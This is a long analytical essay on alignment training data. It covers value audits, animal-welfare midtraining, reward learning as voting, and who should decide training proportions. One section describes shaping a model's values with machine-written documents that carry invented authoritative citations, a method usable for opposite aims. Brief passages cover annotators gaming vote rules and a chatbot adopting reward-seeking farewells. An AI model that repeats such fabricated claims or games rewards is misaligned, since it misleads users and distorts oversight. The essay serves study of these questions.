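No model can tell a nurse from a poisoner when both send exactly the same words. If one sender in 1,000 is a poisoner, refusing everyone makes sense only if answering that one poisoner is worse than refusing the other 999 people. Training on borderline examples can't change that ratio. The developer can look for a reply that gives the nurse most of what they need and the poisoner very little, such as one that explains how to recognise and treat an overdose but leaves out the dose that causes it.

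## Values that users seldom raise

A judge can usually tell from a reply whether a model has helped with a scam or refused a harmless request. Failures that affect only a value the user never mentioned are harder to notice. For example, a model can fully satisfy a user who asks for a beef stew recipe without considering the cattle. People who want developers to add data for such values call them neglected, which is a stronger claim than saying that users seldom raise them.

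### What makes a value neglected

To show that a value is neglected, someone has to find out how much weight it gets in the model's behaviour and argue for how much it deserves. Counting examples in the training data does neither. For instance, crisis messages are rare, but a model that answers nearly all of them well isn't neglecting the people who send them.

A value can be neglected even when users often make requests that bear on it. Users frequently ask for meat recipes such as beef stew, so a training mix that matches real use contains plenty of them. If the model's replies neglect the welfare of cattle, the fault lies in the training responses and in how judges compare them. Oversampling meat recipes would only reinforce the same replies, so the developer would have to change what counts as a good reply.

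Hens and people not yet born can't send prompts, rate answers, or complain to the developer if a model gives them too little weight. The model's answers can still affect them, as when a user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a solvent that will still be in the groundwater in 2090. Their silence isn't evidence that the model gives them too little weight, though, since objects with no interests are silent too. A developer can safely assume that people in 2090 will want clean water. To decide how much weight to give hens, the developer needs evidence about what they feel and a judgement about how much those feelings matter, on which people disagree.

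One way to check whether a model gives weight to an absent party is to vary the stakes for that party while keeping the user's interests fixed. Suppose two hotels are equally good and equally cheap, but one keeps a chained bear for guests to photograph. If the model, asked to book one, never favours the hotel without the bear, the bear's welfare has practically no weight in its choices. Even someone who cares only slightly about bears can call that too little. The check doesn't settle how much a bear should count against a user's money or pleasure, which is a much harder question.

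### The Value Imprint audit

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to count values in alignment data, *Value Imprint*. They searched nine philosophy and science-studies journals for papers on "human value" and grouped what they found into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 items from hh-rlhf, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. The team trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on all of hh-rlhf and on two other public datasets, Alpaca GPT-4 and OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons.

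| | hh-rlhf, labelled by hand | hh-rlhf, preferred responses | Alpaca GPT-4 | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | 31.71% | 26.45% | 5.67% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | 33.84% | 66.56% | 78.17% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | 1.76% | 0.17% | 0.04% |

The last three columns come from the classifier. Justice and rights had the smallest share in every dataset.

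The very small figures are unreliable. The 0.04% for WebGPT, for example, amounts to about eight answers. In a check of 500 items, the classifier chose the correct category 84% of the time. If it mislabelled one in 100 non-rights items as rights, the measured share would be about 1% even in a dataset that contained none. It did well on the rights category in testing, with an F1 score of 0.88, but the test set would have held only about 40 such items. In hh-rlhf, the hand-labelled share is nearly twice the classifier's, so even the better-supported figures are uncertain by a factor of about two.

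A bigger problem is that each item gets only one label, even though a reply can be informative, kind and respectful of someone's rights at once. In one item filed under justice and rights, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" A firm refusal would presumably have received the same label. The classifier also applied the rights label to 1.76% of the preferred responses and 1.76% of the rejected ones. Both responses in a pair follow the same conversation, so the labels seem mostly to reflect the topic of the conversation. They are weak evidence of which values the training rewards.

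Obi and colleagues accept that an uneven distribution needn't make a model perform badly. They worry more that a handful of examples can't cover the many forms that questions of justice take. That worry is reasonable for WebGPT, which has eight such answers, but less convincing for hh-rlhf, which has about 3,000 (1.76% of the preferred responses). The datasets are also several years old, and WebGPT was built for answering factual questions, so there is little reason to expect it to contain much about justice.

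### Newer audits

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) improved on the single label by having a language model list every value it found in each response in four preference datasets, including hh-rlhf. They then picked out the pairs in which only one of the two responses expressed a given value. To test the effects of such data, they trained eight versions of open models with DPO on the pairs for one value at a time, reversing labels where necessary so that the response expressing the value was always the preferred one. They also told each model to express the value.

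| Value | Pairs | Response with the value preferred | Replies expressing it after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 47% | 71% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 45% | 25% |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 46% | 14% |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 51% | 47% |
| Justice | 3,590 | 52% | 50% |

The third column matters most for claims of neglect. Empathy appears in far more pairs than justice, but in slightly over half of them the judges preferred the response without it. A value can therefore appear often in the data without the training encouraging it. However, the empathy labels are unreliable, because human annotators confirmed only 38% of them, compared with 79% of the justice labels.

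The last column also shows that values with more pairs don't always appear in more replies. Justice had less than a quarter as many pairs as curiosity, yet appeared in over three times as many replies. This is partly because the test used prompts on political topics such as fascism, where justice comes up easily. The instruction also accounted for much of how often values appeared. For Mistral's instruction-tuned model, training alone raised the average share of replies expressing the chosen value from 2.8% to 4.5%, while the instruction alone raised it to 42.9%. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found that preference data often have very little effect on the values a model displays.

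An audit can also measure whether each comparison favors or opposes a value. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) does this for 66 values in six preference datasets. For each pair of responses, a language model estimates which one a judge who cared only about a given value would prefer, or whether the judge would be indifferent. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, because it could reveal that the preferred meat recipes are consistently the ones that ignore animals.

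Recorded preferences may be weak evidence of what people value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often make up answers on the spot, especially to questions of value. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A value's small share in the data could therefore reflect hasty answers as much as considered views.

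*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations instead of training data. It used Claude to identify the values expressed in 308,210 conversations between users and Claude from one week in February 2025, and found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of conversations and professionalism in 22.9%, while three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time. Users stated no value in 54.9% of conversations.

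Claude tended to state ethical values openly when it resisted or redirected a user, and it resisted strongly in only 3% of conversations. Harm prevention, for example, appeared mainly in these conversations. A value can thus be rare in a model's replies because few situations call for it. But counting the values that appear can't show where one was missing but should have appeared. The sample also included only conversations that called for interpretation, 44% of the original set, so it probably excluded many plain requests for recipes.

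### Whether animals get too little weight

Among the values that users seldom raise, researchers have studied animal welfare most closely. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket, to 17 models. The models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong.

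Whether this is neglect depends on the standard, and the evidence is mixed if the standard is average opinion. Most people also see nothing wrong with a leather jacket. On a psychological questionnaire, models expressed slightly less speciesism than people do, but when they had to choose whom to save, they picked one human over several animals more often than people did.

Inconsistency is better evidence, because it doesn't require a view on how much animals matter. In writing tasks, the models often justified harm to farmed animals and refused to justify the same harm to other animals. They judged 49% of the statements about fur to be wrong, but only 28% of the statements about meat. These differences follow Western custom, and it is hard to see how custom could affect how much an animal suffers.

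*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when nobody mentions animals. For example, a user might ask an AI travel agent for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the agent can book a bullfight, a flamenco show or one of several other outings. The study ran each of ten models 156 times across 13 such scenarios, with varied prices, ratings and order. An agent choosing at random would avoid harming animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse, down to 19% for GPT-5.5.

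Random choice is a poor standard, though, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the request. An agent that simply served the user well would score below 65%. The researchers have no figures for human travel agents, who might also book the bullfight. The test suggests that animals had little influence on most models' choices, but it doesn't cover a case like that of the two hotels, where the user loses nothing.

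The researchers then gave the agent the instructions of a travel company that favours trips that are good for people, animals and places. The rate of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, averaging 48. The models could evidently recognise the problem, so their earlier choices were not mainly due to a lack of knowledge. A few sentences of instruction may be enough for a company that wants its travel agent to avoid bullfights. Instructions are also easier to inspect and undo than training data, but they help only where a company chooses to write them.

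Proportions may matter here too. Models avoided an activity more often when a larger share of public discussion about it concerned animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58). The correlation with the total amount of such discussion was weaker, at 0.30. With only 13 scenarios, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

### Training on documents about animal welfare

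Some researchers have used documents to give neglected values more weight in training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) did this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training on requests and answers. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write about 2,700 policy memos, research abstracts, news articles and similar documents that associate concern for animals with good results, without telling the reader to care about animals. Many present it as a research finding that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-humans. Anthropic has used documents in a similar way to shape Claude's character.

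The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the documents and compared it with a copy trained on a similar number of questions and compassionate answers about animals. They then trained both on ordinary examples unrelated to animals. The scores are for ANIMA, a test with 26 questions:

| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
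| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first row probably exaggerates the advantage of documents. One model was trained on 5.12 million tokens of documents about animals, and the other on 0.19 million tokens of answers, about 27 times fewer. These answers were also very short, averaging 74 tokens. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, which introduced an earlier version of the test, reports that its scoring penalises short answers. It gives a score of 55.5% for the same Llama model with no animal training. If the two versions are comparable, training on the short answers made the model worse at the test, and its 40% is a very weak baseline. This would also explain why that model's score rose after training on examples unrelated to animals.

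Another concern is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. When other models wrote documents from the same template, scores were lower, at 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast and 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 46.7% for Gemini. The researchers suggest that Gemini writes better documents for this purpose, but a judge that favours its own style would produce the same pattern.

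The researchers also have a stake in the result. Their organisation, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, built the test with Sentient Futures, a group that works on behalf of animals, according to the test's page, *ANIMA*. In a summary, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) ask readers for funding to continue the work. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the researchers openly report the weaknesses of their comparison. *An Empirical Review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* found that the test correctly ranked versions of another model, from one told to regard animals as unfeeling machines to one told to reject speciesism. So the test measures something about attitudes to animals, though not the size of any difference in conduct.

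Some of the documents' effect remained after 5,000 ordinary examples, although their lead over the other animal data had gone (last row of the table). In a separate comparison, the researchers trained a copy of the model on documents about urban density. After 5,000 ordinary examples, the animal version scored 55.7% on ANIMA and the urban version 44.8%. However, 5,000 examples is very little compared with a commercial model's later training.

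The animal version also showed more compassion for people than the urban version did, although the documents never mentioned people. This difference also persisted after ordinary training. The evidence comes from a short test that the researchers wrote themselves, but it goes against the fear that concern for animals must reduce concern for humans.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that such effects would last in a commercial model. The team trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well when tempted, roughly 85 times as many documents as in the animal study. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

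On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On most tests of ordinary chat, the copy trained on good behaviour and the copy trained on bad behaviour did about equally well, and at least as well as the copy with no documents. On one test, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. On agent tasks, the three copies' averages didn't differ significantly.

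OpenAI studied a different value and used one particular collection of stories, so its result doesn't rule out that documents about animals could work. But ANIMA consists of written questions, which are much closer to the training documents than a task like booking a holiday as an agent. So far, documents about animals have changed a small model's written answers, but nobody has shown that they affect how a large model acts.

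### The argument from neglect

The case for adding such data has four premises:

1. A model's answers affect parties and values that users don't mention.
2. Users' prompts and reactions won't correct the model if it gives those values too little weight.
3. Some of those values do get too little weight.
4. Adding data would give them more, without doing greater harm elsewhere.

Answers can affect others besides the user. Helping someone book tickets to a bullfight, for example, affects the bull. User feedback seldom corrects answers that neglect these effects. Some users care about animals and complain, but a person who wants a meat stew has no reason to rate a good recipe poorly.

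Many arguments for reweighting go wrong because they rely on an audit to show that some values get too little weight. The finding that rights make up less than 2% of the data doesn't show this, because audits don't measure weight and no rule connects a value's importance to the share of conversations about it. Truthfulness, for example, matters in nearly every reply but is rarely the topic. To show that a value gets too little weight, supporters have to point to behaviour, such as the inconsistent treatment of farmed animals, and argue that it is wrong.

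Developers can reweight training data toward animal welfare without claiming that a pig counts as much as a person. Most people already think it wrong to cause severe suffering for a trivial benefit, and a model falls short of that view if it ignores such suffering even when the user would lose nothing by avoiding it. The argument for reweighting gets weaker as the proposed weight on animal welfare rises. In one ANIMA question, a model has to choose between saving a farmed pig and a wild boar. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the boar because its loss would matter more to the ecosystem, and the judge marked this as prejudice. A commenter on Sentient Futures' post objected that one could disagree with the answer without finding it prejudiced. A developer who trained a model to score highly on ANIMA would adopt the test-makers' side of that dispute.

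The claim that added data does more good than harm needs separate evidence for each value. Arora and colleagues found that training for any of their 15 values, including honesty, made models more likely to validate whatever the user said. Models trained for creativity refused fewer harmful requests than models trained for violence. In the animal study, the documents did not change scores for general ability or resistance to jailbreaks. But the animal version gave less practical advice on ANIMA than the urban version, and it seemed to defer to humans less on some questions. A developer would want to know about that last effect before adding such data to a more powerful model.

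### The same method for opposite values

A meat producers' association could use the same template to write 2,700 documents in which concern for animals leads to waste and hunger. Generating the original documents took about two hours. If the method works, it presumably works for either side, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh warn of this.

Supporters of reweighting can fairly reply that any training method can serve bad values. Demonstrations can teach cruelty as well as kindness, and matching the data to users would reproduce whatever prejudices they have. The possibility of misuse is therefore no reason to avoid reweighting toward good values. But the developer still needs a reason, independent of the method, to think the chosen values are good.

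The objection applies more strongly to how these documents work. The template requires Gemini to make each one authoritative, with realistic statistics. One sample memo credits the University of California, Berkeley, with showing that AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-humans, and cites an International Union for Conservation of Nature review of 120 studies. Both are invented, though the institutions are real, and the researchers report that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective. Someone who learned to care about animals from such documents would have good reason to feel deceived.

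A model trained this way might also repeat the false claims to users, which would sacrifice honesty for compassion. A developer can avoid this by using real studies, open moral argument or clearly labelled fiction. The meat producers could do the same, but their documents would then have to be factually accurate, so the two sides would no longer be on equal terms. Nobody seems to have tested whether truthful documents work as well. Even if they do, they can't settle a dispute over how much an animal's suffering matters, so it would still be unclear who may decide that a value is neglected.

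### Unasked moralising

Wasted time is a weak objection to mentioning caged hens in an omelette recipe, even though the person asking probably doesn't want to hear about them. Suppose a chatbot adds one sentence about hens to 2,000 recipes, each reader spends three seconds on it, and one of them switches to free-range eggs for a year. Together, the readers spend 100 minutes on the sentence. If the person who switches eats 150 eggs a year and a hen lays 300, the switch keeps one hen out of a cage for six months, which many people would consider worth the 100 minutes.

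Repetition and trust are more serious problems. A user who cooks every day will keep seeing the sentence about hens after they have learned what it says. Advocates concerned with the climate, farm workers' pay or cholesterol could each ask for a sentence about the omelette too. Users who feel that a chatbot is preaching may ignore its warnings when they matter, or switch to a competitor that never mentions hens, which would not help animals.

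A good answer sometimes includes information the user didn't ask for. ANIMA includes a question from a farmer who wants to spray 1,200 acres of maize against aphids, and one of its criteria is whether the model notices large-scale harm to animals that the prompt doesn't mention. A competent adviser would bring up bees and nearby streams anyway. The same goes for a city that wants to move a colony of foxes. The information could still change what the farmer or the city decides, whereas someone showing off a new leather jacket has already bought it.

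A developer can also give a value weight in the model's actions without having the model mention it. For example, when two hotels suit the user equally well, the agent can book the one that doesn't keep a bear. This would need different training data from a collection of thoughtful answers about animals, because what a model says can differ from what it does. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the leading models that Sentient Futures tested on written questions. But as a travel agent in the study by Brazilek and colleagues, it avoided the harmful option only about 37% of the time, and 54% when its instructions mentioned animals.

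An agent should make a choice for animal welfare without telling the user only when the user loses nothing by it. If a tourist would have preferred a bullfight and the agent books flamenco without saying why, the tourist has more reason to complain than if the agent had briefly mentioned the bull's welfare. When the tourist's wishes conflict with the animal's welfare, the agent should name both options, mention what happens to the bull, and let the tourist choose.

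## Who should set the proportions

An AI travel agent can show a tourist both the bullfight and the flamenco show and let the tourist choose. A developer can't let each user choose the training data, because the same data shape the replies that everyone gets. Collecting judgements from many people and letting the reward model average them wouldn't make the developer neutral, because the developer would still have to choose among several ways of averaging, which can produce different winners when people disagree.

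### Reward learning as an election

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to stop lending money to a brother who drinks. Response A is a blunt yes. Response B weighs the considerations and leans gently towards yes. Response C declines to advise. Of the people judging these responses, 60% rank A first, B second and C last. The other 40% dislike bluntness so much that they rank B first, C second and A last.

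If the developer compares only A and B, A wins with 60% of the vote. Now add C, and give each response the sum of its vote shares in its two contests:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.4 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind and nobody ranks C first. This way of scoring is called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count when its judges disagree. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can score each response independently.

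Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version. At the minimum of the training loss, its slope with respect to each reward is zero, which means that

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

where $z$ is a response drawn at random from those in the comparisons and $\text{Borda}(y)$ is the average share of judges who prefer $y$ to it. The right-hand side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

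Solving these equations for the example gives B about 0.31 more reward than A when the data include C, and A 0.41 more than B when they don't. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the trained model is about 450 times as likely to give B as A when the data include C, and about 3,300 times as likely to give A as B when they leave it out.

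Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable over responses that a narrower majority loves. That seems sensible for advising someone about their brother, but it would work badly for a factual question on which 40% of the judges are mistaken, because the winner could be a vague reply that offends nobody.

A developer can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Many teams clean their data by replacing each set of conflicting judgements with the majority's choice. In the example, A beats both B and C by majority, so A wins again after this cleaning. More generally, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining people's preferences.

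Judges who understand the rule can exploit it. If just over a third of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this incentive. Someone paid by the hour to compare recipes has little reason to lie, but a political campaign might do so if a company trained its model on public ratings.

### Near-copies and crowded topics

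Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and this repetition can also decide which answer wins. Suppose the comparisons include four near-identical versions of A, the blunt yes, and judges split evenly between them. Each version then scores 2.7, against 2.6 for B and 1.6 for C, so A leads again because the model that wrote the responses happened to write it four times.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward learning has this weakness, and tested it on the prompt "Describe Paris". They had GPT-4o-mini write the descriptions and play three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model scored romance highest with the original descriptions, but scored art highest after the researchers added near-copies.

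Their remedy is to give each response an importance weight proportional to how much of the space of possible responses lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies therefore share a weight. If the three answers about the brother each cover a third of that space, the four versions of A together count as one answer, and B wins however many copies there are. In the Paris test, the weighted method gave roughly the same scores with and without the copies.

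The experiment used one prompt and no human judges, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is. Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity. A gentle yes and a blunt yes count as near-copies if the developer compares the advice itself, but as quite different if the developer compares how it is delivered. So the weighting limits the effect of accidental duplicates, but somebody still has to decide which differences matter.

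The mix of prompts can distort the result even when every judge agrees. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that score a response as a weighted sum of fixed features. In some cases such a model, fitted in the usual way, gives the higher score to a response that every judge thinks is worse, because other comparisons are more numerous or differ more in their features and so pull the weights the wrong way. The theorem shows only that this can happen in a simple kind of model, but a developer with ninety-nine recipe comparisons for every crisis comparison still can't assume that the reward model will reflect unanimous judgements about the crisis.

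### Users, through what they ask

Users have the most obvious claim to set the proportions. They know what they want help with, and they suffer most of the consequences when a training recipe fails. Under prompt matching, each message they send increases the share of similar messages in the training data.

If alignment data mirrors what users ask, the people who use the chatbot most have far more influence over it than others. Suppose that of 1,000 users, ten send 200 messages a week each and the rest send two each. The ten send 2,000 messages in total, and the other 990 send 1,980. In the public WildChat logs, a few very busy IP addresses account for many of the conversations. A developer can correct for this by giving every user the same total weight, but a person who stopped using the chatbot after one bad answer still has less influence over later data than someone who stayed.

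The most serious objection is that votes don't record how much is at stake for each voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Customer feedback therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, and some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

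If 80 students each lose one point of benefit from reading an irrelevant paragraph about the grant, and the other 20 each gain 50 points, mentioning the grant does far more good than harm. But the comparisons show only that 80 students preferred the reply that left it out. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover people's average rewards from such comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two judges. Users' reactions have the same defect. For example, Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users reacted to farewells with hearts.

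Usage is therefore good evidence of what people need help with, and poor evidence of how much each kind of help matters.

### Developers and the annotators they hire

Developers can claim the authority to set the proportions because customers can leave them, courts can hold them liable, and only they can try several data mixes and measure the results. Meta's Llama 3 team found that its smaller model needed a larger share of safety data than its bigger one, which no outside body could have known in advance.

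AI companies know how to train a model toward a target, but that gives them no special insight into what the target should be. Nobody elected them, and they profit from some answers more than others. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that even when a company trains its model on a written list of principles, known as a constitution, its board may choose the principles.

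Annotators read the responses more closely than most people do, and their choices directly shape the reward model, but they are in a weaker position than this suggests because they work from instructions that somebody else wrote. Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT at OpenAI in 2022, were unusually frank about whose preferences it reflected. They said it reflected those of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers whose prompts made up much of the data. They didn't claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

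In that account, customers affected which situations the model trained on, researchers defined a good response, and contractors applied the definition. Replacing the 40 contractors with 40,000 would not change the influence of the customers or the researchers.

### Experts

Clinicians are a better guide than a majority vote to which reply helps a suicidal person, because they have seen what happens after different replies and most users and programmers haven't. That is why OpenAI involved clinicians in its work on sensitive conversations.

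Experts' knowledge covers less than a developer might like. Clinicians can say that a reply to someone in crisis should ask about immediate danger, but they have no special knowledge of how much of other users' time is worth wasting to prevent one bad reply. The best mix partly depends on that tradeoff when the model can't distinguish crisis messages from others. Experts also disagree with one another, and the developer chooses which ones to invite. A company that wanted fewer refusals on biology questions would get different advice from laboratory scientists than from biosecurity specialists.

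Experts are most convincing when people share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Nearly everyone wants a suicidal user to survive, but people disagree about how much a caged hen matters, and an expert on hens can settle only part of that dispute.

### Representative panels

A panel that resembles the public can claim to speak for people who would never apply for annotation work. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, an exercise they called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed as well as one trained on the company's own constitution, or better. It also argues that a written constitution makes public debate easier, since people can read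 a list of principles but not thousands of scattered choices by annotators.

Equal performance suggests that public input needn't make a model worse, but it is much weaker evidence that participants got the behaviour they voted for. Staff had to merge overlapping proposals and reword them as instructions, and Bachmann and colleagues note that the process did not formally guarantee how votes would affect the result. A principle such as "be fair" also doesn't specify how many training prompts should test fairness.

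In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank responses to contested prompts. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It found broad agreement and changed some of the passages that participants disagreed with. Participants had only an advisory role, since OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which changes to accept.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, went further and let a panel's composition determine the training data. They used PRISM, a public dataset of conversations and ratings from about 1,500 people, which also records details such as each person's age and religion. One version of their method selects 145 people by lottery, with quotas that match US adults on seven characteristics, and trains only on their judgements. Another keeps everyone and minimises

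$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i w_i \cdot \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \ell_{ij}$$

Here $w_i$ is person $i$'s chance of being picked for the panel, $N_i$ is the number of comparisons that person made, $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss on one of them, and $Z$ is the sum of the $w_i$. People from groups that are scarce in PRISM get a higher $w_i$. Dividing by $N_i$ gives people with equal chances the same total weight, so if one of them made 60 comparisons and another made six, each of the second person's comparisons counts ten times as much.

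The researchers trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them against the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI. The panel version came first under all six ways of combining the rankings, and the weighted version beat ordinary training on everyone's data. The panel's data was a subset of the full set, so the panel version did better with fewer judgements.

The result is encouraging, but the panel was less American than its quotas suggest. The researchers drew it from the whole PRISM pool, so a participant from another country could fill a place meant for an American of the same age, sex and religion. The quotas also matched each characteristic separately, so a panel could contain the right number of women and the right number of pensioners but no female pensioners. Because PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, selecting people changed the topics of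 the training data as well as the judgements, and the study can't separate the two effects.

Bachmann and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which people vote on what share of a dataset each type of data should make up. The result again depends on how the votes are combined. Suppose five panel members want crisis messages to make up 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60% of the data. The average is 15.6% and the median is 5%. If the last member exaggerates and asks for 100%, the average rises to 23.6% but the median is still 5%. With several types of data, however, the medians may not add up to 100%. If three people each want 80% for a different type and 10% for each of the other two, every type has a median of 10%, for a total of only 30%.

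A more basic problem with such a vote is that panel members can't know what behaviour a 5% share will produce, and the researchers who train the model often don't know either until they try it. It would be better to ask the panel how bad different mistakes are, for example how many useless refusals it would accept to prevent one dangerous answer. The developer could then look for a mix that meets that target.

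### People who never use the model

Bachmann and colleagues use "stakeholders" to mean everyone affected by a system, which can include the public at large. The principle is hard to reject. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner, the partner has more at stake in the reply than most of the chatbot's users.

In practice, it is hard to decide who counts and for how much. Bachmann and colleagues leave this open, though they suggest that different decisions may call for different weights, and that advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who lack the time or technical knowledge to take part. But a representative's right to speak for others can also be disputed. For example, the researchers who wrote training documents on behalf of animals had no mandate from animals or from the public.

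Representation can still help where a group would otherwise have no influence. One annotator for a multilingual safety dataset wrote a Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao, an Indigenous people whom the education system has left out, shouldn't go to school. A Badjao child is unlikely to appear in a chatbot's logs as a user but could easily be the subject of that prompt. The annotator could tell without consulting the Badjao that a reply defending their exclusion would be wrong. In a dispute over how to teach Badjao history, however, a developer should consult some Badjao people.

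### Governments

Elected governments can claim a mandate that no company or panel has, and they can enforce their decisions. The strongest objection to letting them set the proportions is that a government can use this power to favour its own views, which is especially tempting with a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people. The European Union and the United States have made quite different demands that bear on training data.

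The EU's AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for their purpose. High-risk uses include recruitment and education, so a general chatbot doesn't fall under the rule merely by being a chatbot. Where the rule does apply, matching what users ask may not be enough. A hiring system's data should suit the applicants it will assess, even though recruiters type the queries.

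This duty isn't yet in force for those uses. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the data requirements. According to the European Parliament's timetable briefing, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the whole Act is expected to apply in 2028. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has mainly given itself more time.

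The US demands concern ideology and apply only to models that the federal government buys. An executive order of July 2025 requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, Vought (2025) told agencies how to carry out the order. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

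Two large federal buyers have since moved in different directions. A new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency had dropped an earlier ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The clause asks contractors for reasonable efforts to make a model accurate and objective on factual questions, and it lets the government test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content". On 20 October, the Pentagon issued purchasing guidance that restated the order's principles and called compliance mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

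A buyer can reasonably demand truthful answers to factual questions and can test for them. Neutrality is harder to define, since even the choice of which responses to compare can change which one wins. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. Many Americans would choose a different example, and a later president could substitute one. Enforcement has also been loose so far. Hickok (2026) objects that the budget office's memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny.

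Harper quotes a useful exception in the order, which lets developers encode such judgements if users prompt them or can readily see them. That makes openness an alternative to neutrality, and one that developers can actually achieve.

### Three decisions instead of one

Each of these groups has a good claim to only part of the decision. The dispute is easier to resolve if the developer treats the minimum standard for grave situations, the balance among contested values, and tone as separate decisions.

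The minimum standard should be set first, as a level of performance instead of a share of the data. For example, clinicians could define an acceptable reply to a suicidal user, and a regulator or the company could require that 99 in 100 replies meet the definition in tests. The developer would then use whatever data mix achieves this. It makes little sense to base the standard on how often users raise a topic, because most users will never need it and the few who do need it very badly.

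Advocates for any cause will be tempted to call it grave. A fair test is whether people who disagree about politics and morality would still agree that a given reply was a failure. They would readily agree about a reply that told a suicidal teenager how to die, but not about one that recommended an omelette without mentioning the welfare of hens, so most of the argument over animal welfare belongs with the contested values.

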